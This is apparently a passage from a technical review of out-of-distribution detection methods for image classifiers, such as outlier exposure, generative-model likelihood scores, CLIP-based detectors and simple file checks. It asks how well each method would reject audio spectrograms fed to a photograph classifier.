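One could also measure the effect of recording conditions directly. *PatchDSU* (2025) studies whether a classifier still recognises the same keywords when they are cut out of two other speech collections, LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM, with all audio at 16 kHz. If a detector rejected many of these recordings, it would be reacting to the speaker, the surrounding speech or the recording conditions, because the words are known.

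### Which conclusions from CIFAR carry over

The choice of unknowns matters for spectrograms too. With keywords as the known sounds, nearest neighbour accepts 2.7% of Voxforge but 52.3% of Speech Commands. Swapping which of two datasets is known also changes the results, as Roady and colleagues found with photographs. Nearest neighbour accepts 4.7% of vocal sounds when keywords are known, and 53.7% of keywords when vocal sounds are known. Both classifiers were about 90% accurate, so accuracy doesn't explain the difference.

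Comparing an input's feature direction with those of individual training examples works fairly well on both kinds of data. This is encouraging for cosine distance, but Bukhsh and Saeed didn't test the same nearest-neighbour method with feature length included, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from ignoring length.

On photographs, detectors usually do worse with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 than with the 10 of CIFAR-10. The audio results don't show this pattern consistently. With MobileNet, nearest neighbour does much better on 31 keywords than on six vocal sounds, but with EfficientNet it does slightly worse (19.6% against 16.7%). The two datasets also contain different kinds of sound, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of classes.

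Findings about training methods may not carry over to audio either. In CIFAR-10 tests by Wang and colleagues, mixup made the energy score less effective at detection. Wilkinghoff and Kurth trained their scene classifier with mixup but didn't measure its effect on detection. The effect could be different for audio because two sounds often occur together, whereas a blend of two photographs looks unnatural.

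These acceptance rates can't be used as estimates for a photograph classifier. A network trained on keywords has learned features that distinguish sounds, and nearest neighbour relies on those features. Training on CIFAR-10 doesn't require them, so a network trained on it may give a cough and a spoken word almost the same feature vector. The detector would still reject both sounds if that vector were far from those of all ten CIFAR classes.

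## Experiments that give the detector more information

Most of the detectors described so far use only a classifier and its training photographs. Researchers have also tried adding examples of unfamiliar inputs, a model that estimates how probable each picture is, an encoder trained on captioned pictures, or simple checks on the raw data. For spectrograms, it matters most whether any of these methods has detected a kind of data that nobody had prepared it for.

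### Training on outliers

Researchers call examples of unfamiliar inputs outliers. The oldest way to use them is to add a reject class, an extra output for outliers. The sixth class in the apple-leaf experiment was a reject class. Shah had to restart training from the ImageNet weights in that experiment because adding an output to the finished classifier disrupted its features.

Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich proposed in 2018, keeps the original outputs and trains the network to be undecided about outliers. Known photographs contribute the usual loss, −log p for the correct class. With K known classes, an outlier contributes

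L = −(1/K) × (log p₁ + … + log p_K)

which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. With three classes, the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give a loss of 3.08, while equal ones give 1.10. After training, MSP should be low for any input that resembles the outliers.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, use the same formula for outliers and call it the entropic open-set loss. They prefer it to a reject class, which has to gather all unknown inputs in one region of the feature space, however similar some are to a known class. Their objectosphere loss also adds a penalty that depends on the length of the feature vector h:

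- for a known input, λ × max(ξ − ‖h‖, 0)²
- for an outlier, λ × ‖h‖²

Here ξ is the desired minimum vector length for known inputs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If ξ is 10, a vector of length 5 adds 25λ to the loss for both known inputs and outliers, but training lengthens the vector for a known input and shortens it for an outlier. If the final layer has no constants, a vector of length zero makes all logits zero and all probabilities equal, which minimizes both the penalty and the entropic loss for an outlier.

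The extra settings need tuning, and the benefit varies. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, an ordinary reject class did better than both new losses at very low false-positive rates. The objectosphere network did better than the reject class only when Dhamija and colleagues multiplied the network's probabilities by the feature norm.

They also found that the choice of outliers matters. Training a classifier of handwritten digits with CIFAR photographs as outliers did not help it reject handwritten letters, but training it with letters did help it reject CIFAR photographs. Letters share many attributes with digits, so the network has to learn finer distinctions to separate them.

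It is doubtful that the same holds for photographs, which would mean that a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with similar photographs as outliers should also reject spectrograms. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets with new classes but not on MNIST digits, probably because the digits differ so much from natural images. These digits look more like spectrograms than most test images do, so this failure deserves more weight than the successes. Outlier exposure also reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on known classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%, since it trains the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs.

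### How well outliers surround the known classes

Abbasi, Shui and colleagues (2019), in *Toward Metrics for Differentiating Out-of-Distribution Sets*, looked for a way to choose outliers without training a new network for every candidate set. They reasoned that good outliers should surround all the known classes closely, so that inputs further away also fall on the rejected side. They pass the outliers through an ordinary classifier and compute three quantities:

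- Softmax-based entropy measures how evenly the outliers spread over the known classes. If qₖ is the share of outliers that the classifier assigns to class k, the entropy is −(q₁ log q₁ + q₂ log q₂ + …). It is 0 if they all get the same label and log 10, or 2.30, if they spread evenly over ten.
- Coverage ratio starts from each outlier's four nearest known training examples in feature space. It is the share of known examples that appear among the neighbours of at least one outlier.
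- Coverage distance is the average distance between outliers and these neighbours.

A good outlier set has high entropy and high coverage, and the distance matters less. Abbasi and colleagues tested this with classifiers of house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10 photographs and ten kinds of city sound (Urban-Sound). The candidate outliers for the image classifiers were other image datasets and Gaussian noise. For the sound classifier, they were environmental sounds (ECS), spoken commands, recordings of everyday surroundings (TuT) and white noise. The researchers removed outlier classes that overlapped with the known ones.

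The table shows networks with a reject class, trained on the real dataset that the measures rated worst or best. All figures are percentages.

| Known classes | Training outliers | Accuracy | Known inputs rejected | Unknown inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | None | 95.53 | – | – |
| SVHN | ISUN scenes (worst) | 95.11 | 0 | 47.23 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 (best) | 95.38 | 0.34 | 99.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 88.04 | – | – |
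| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (worst) | 87.75 | 0.03 | 21.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (best) | 85.37 | 5.65 | 85.10 |
| Urban-Sound | None | 67.27 | – | – |
| Urban-Sound | Spoken commands (worst) | 65.05 | 2.02 | 26.07 |
| Urban-Sound | ECS (best) | 63.13 | 12.02 | 55.40 |

The choice of outliers makes a very large difference in all three cases. It also affects how many known inputs the network rejects. With the best outliers, the sound network rejects 12% of known sounds. Accuracy falls by 4.1 percentage points and the share of wrong labels falls by 7.9 points, so about two thirds of the rejected sounds would have been mislabeled anyway.

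The last column seems to include the outlier dataset used in training, which would flatter every row. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a 2026 benchmark paper, rules this out by drawing training and test outliers from separate groups. Abbasi and colleagues do report results on unseen datasets alone for networks trained to give outliers equal probabilities:

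| Known classes | Training outliers | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ISUN | 94.73% | 31.97% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 99.25% | 4.39% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 99.75% | 0.41% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 99.75% | 1.10% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 99.86% | 0.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 86.38% | 75.04% |
| CIFAR-10 | ISUN | 86.20% | 77.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 93.31% | 38.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 93.89% | 34.44% |
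| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 93.03% | 26.13% |
| Urban-Sound | Spoken commands | 59.15% | 63.06% |
| Urban-Sound | TuT | 45.40% | 85.08% |
| Urban-Sound | ECS | 71.41% | 60.67% |

Choosing outliers by these measures gives the lowest FPR95 each time, but on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet gives a slightly higher AUROC than the chosen set. On city sounds, the detector still accepts 61% of unseen kinds of sound even with the best outliers. The rows aren't strictly comparable because each average leaves out a different dataset.

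Gaussian noise was a poor choice of outlier. The classifiers assigned most of the noise images to a few classes, and networks trained on noise had the lowest average rejection rates. Spectrograms could have the same problem. If a photograph classifier labels nearly all of them "airplane", training on them would do little to help it reject outliers that it would otherwise assign to other classes, although it would presumably still learn to reject similar spectrograms.

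The two image networks trained on the best outliers also rejected most adversarial images once the perturbation was strong, although neither had trained on such images. However, these adversarial images were made from photographs or house numbers in the known classes. Abbasi and colleagues did not give the image networks any sounds.

### One outlier can be enough, or worse than none

*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) studies a simpler task in which one class, such as airplanes, is normal and the detector must flag everything else. One of its methods trains a network to produce short output vectors for normal pictures and longer ones for outliers, then uses the vector's squared length as the anomaly score.

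This method reached an average AUROC of 79.3% on ten ImageNet classes with one well-chosen outlier photograph, but only 39.2%, below chance, with the worst choice. An ordinary two-class classifier was more sensitive to the choice, ranging from 75.5% down to 26.3%. Liznerski and colleagues found these outliers with an evolutionary search that used the test results, so they showed that one picture can contain enough information, but not how to choose it without those results.

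Randomly chosen outliers also worked well in larger numbers. On 30 ImageNet classes, about 256 were enough for the two-class classifier to beat the best earlier methods. The detector needed more outliers when the normal data contained many classes, as with a CIFAR-10 classifier.

Random photographs helped little when the task did not involve ordinary objects. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, adding more photographs barely improved the detector, which reached about 70%, compared with about 99% for a specialised method.

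More recent training methods still involve trade-offs between metrics. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses 100 ImageNet classes as known and 800 others as outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, its method lowers FPR95 from 69.17% to 63.57% and raises accuracy from 77.26% to 78.90%, but it also lowers AUROC from 85.78% to 80.78%.

### Probable pictures and simple pictures

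Rejecting images that have a low probability density under a generative model can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that computes this density exactly, on CIFAR-10. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of colour values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test photographs averaged 3.464, while SVHN house numbers, which Glow had not been trained on, averaged 2.389. Over the 3,072 colour values in an image, the house numbers' advantage adds up to about 3,300 bits.

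The same reversal occurred with two other kinds of generative model and with other pairs of datasets. It did not occur when a model was trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10. Stopping training early would not have prevented the reversal.

An input can have a high density and still be atypical. Suppose an input consists of 3,072 independent numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The all-zero input has the highest density, about e¹⁵³⁶ times that of a typical sample, yet practically no sample comes close to it. Nalisnick and colleagues analyzed a restricted version of Glow and likewise explained the reversal by the averages and variances of the data and the curvature of the model.

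In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) traced the problem to visual complexity. Among 12 datasets, a model trained on CIFAR-10 gave the highest densities to single-colour images, followed by three datasets of grey shapes on black, and the lowest to random noise. They also averaged noise over larger and larger blocks until the image was a single colour, and the density rose at every step. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between an image's density and its size after lossless compression was −0.9 or stronger.

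They correct for this by subtracting the compressed size L, also in bits per dimension:

S = −log₂ p(x)/d − L(x)

where p(x) is the model's density and d the number of colour values. A high S means unfamiliar. In an invented example, a photograph takes 3 bits under the model and 4 in compressed form, so S is −1. A flat image takes 0.3 and 0.05, so S is 0.25. The model rates the flat image as far more probable, but a general-purpose compressor does even better on it, which shows that the model has no special knowledge of such images.

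These are the AUROCs for Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The two-sided test treats densities far above or below the average as unfamiliar.

| Unknown images | Low density | Large compressed size | Two-sided density test | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single colour | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.963 | 1.000 |
| MNIST digits | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.083 | 0.077 | 0.845 | 0.950 |
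| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.483 | 0.576 | 0.736 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.548 | 0.585 | 0.716 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.931 |
| Noise | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

S has no settings fitted to unknown examples, so its success on digits, flat colours and noise is better evidence that it would work on unplanned inputs than the same success from a method tuned on each dataset. However, its performance depends on the compressor, and the AUROC for house numbers drops to 0.787 with PNG instead of the more efficient FLIF format.

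Serrà and colleagues report no false-alarm rate at a fixed threshold. They found that Glow's S separated CIFAR-10 test photographs from the training photographs with an AUROC of 0.618, so a threshold set on training photographs would probably reject too many new ones. The method also requires a second, fairly large network, which took some hours to train on one graphics card.

A detector that uses density alone would probably rate a smooth spectrogram, such as silence or a short word on a black background, as more familiar than a photograph, while the two-sided test and S should both reject it. The digits and clothing in the table are good stand-ins because Serrà and colleagues copied the images' grey values into three channels, as people often do with spectrograms.

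Noisy spectrograms are harder to predict. Full-colour noise takes about 8 bits per colour value to encode, but noise copied into three channels has only 8 independent bits per pixel, or 2.7 per colour value. CIFAR-10 test photographs average 2.2 bits per colour value under PixelCNN++, the second model in the study. If a model makes full use of the copying, a spectrogram of hiss could have a density close to a photograph's, so even the two-sided test would miss it. S might still detect it, but nobody seems to have tested this.

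Newer generative models have the same weakness, a bias towards simple images. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms it in rectified flows, a recent kind of image generator, and cites earlier evidence of it in diffusion models.

### Encoders trained on pictures and captions

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, so it has information about far more than the known classes. Liznerski and colleagues used it as a detector without further training. They compute the cosine similarity between a picture and each of two phrases, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something", then multiply both values by 100 and apply a softmax. If the similarity is 0.25 for "ship" and 0.22 for "something", the probability of "something" is only 0.05 and the picture counts as a ship.

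CLIP's average AUROC was 98.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on textures, but only 59.0% on MNIST, where earlier methods trained on the digits reached about 98%. Fine-tuning CLIP with outliers raised the MNIST figure to 96.0%. The low score before fine-tuning shows that CLIP's advantage can disappear on images unlike ordinary photographs. The MNIST task was to tell one digit from the others, so the score doesn't mean that CLIP would confuse a digit with a ship.

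*Beyond Raw Similarity* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method, MM-Log, with a range of others built on CLIP. MM-Log uses the original CLIP vectors for the picture and the class name, along with versions adapted to the known classes. The score for a class is the sum of the four cosines between the two picture vectors and the two text vectors. If the adapted network is overconfident about an unfamiliar picture, the original vectors may match less closely and lower the total.

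The next table shows FPR95 with the thousand ImageNet classes as known. "Far average" covers plants and animals, textures and two sets of scenes.

| Method | Year | Textures | Far average | NINCO photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT | 2025 | 45.8% | 26.0% | not tested |
| CMA | 2025 | 45.2% | 39.3% | 65.6% |
| FA | 2025 | 28.3% | 31.4% | 70.4% |
| MM-Log | 2026 | 27.6% | 18.5% | 59.4% |

MM-Log has the best average, but its lead over FA on textures is much smaller than the standard deviation across its own training runs (6.3 points). Tamang and colleagues report that MM-Log lost no accuracy on known classes and classified ImageNet photographs more accurately than the methods they compared it with.

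All these test images, including the textures, are photographs, so the results provide little evidence about sound. MM-Log's internal check may not help much, because the original and adapted versions both come from CLIP. If the original places a spectrogram close to "window blind", for example, the adapted version could easily do the same. The NINCO unit tests remain the closest evidence, and CLIP's success on them depended on whether the detector applied a softmax to its cosines.

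One could add the phrase "a spectrogram" to CLIP's list of class names and reject any image that matches it better than the other names. CLIP may well have learned the word from captions. This method would be easy to try, but it would catch only the kinds of input that someone had thought to list.

### Checks before classification

A program can often identify an audio file from its first few bytes. Rejecting such files causes no false alarms among correctly stored photographs, but this check misses a spectrogram saved as a PNG. Checking the range of values catches a spectrogram still in decibels but misses one that has been rescaled. Checking whether the three colour channels are identical catches every grey spectrogram copied into all three, but it also rejects every black-and-white photograph and misses spectrograms whose channels differ.

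Compressed file size could be a strong check. In Serrà and colleagues' results, treating large files as suspicious gives an AUROC of 0.000 for flat images and digits, because every one of them compressed better than practically every photograph. Treating small files as suspicious instead would raise this to 1.000, and would raise the AUROC for house numbers from 0.077 to 0.923. Accepting only files within a certain size range would therefore catch flat images, digits and full-colour noise without a neural network. But photographs of fog or clear sky also compress well and would cause some of the false alarms.

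O'Mahony, O'Sullivan and Nikolov (2024), in *On the detection of anomalous or out-of-distribution data in vision models*, tried a more elaborate check based on Benford's law. In many natural collections of numbers, the first digit d occurs with frequency

p(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

so about 30.1% of the numbers start with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. Pixel values don't follow this law, but a transform of them often does. The check converts a picture to grey, cuts it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and expresses each block as a sum of cosine waves. It then counts the first digits of the wave strengths and measures how far their frequencies are from Benford's.

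O'Mahony and colleagues applied this check to 50,000 ImageNet photographs and to versions with blur, fog, altered contrast or Gaussian noise. The typical deviation increased for most of these changes, but not for mild or moderate noise, even though the noise made AlexNet less accurate. They recommend the check only as a supplement to other methods and expect it to miss new kinds of object in ordinary photographs.

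They report median deviations but no false-alarm rate, so the overlap between ordinary and altered pictures at a usable threshold is unknown. They also cite earlier work that found pictures of only a small part of a scene fit the law poorly, so close-ups might cause false alarms.

They didn't test spectrograms. Silence would need a special rule, because every wave strength in a completely black picture is zero, and zero has no first digit to count. CIFAR photographs would also be difficult, because a 32-by-32 picture has only 16 blocks and 1,024 wave strengths, compared with 50,176 for a 224-by-224 ImageNet picture. With fewer numbers, the digit frequencies of ordinary photographs would vary more by chance, so the threshold would have to be looser.
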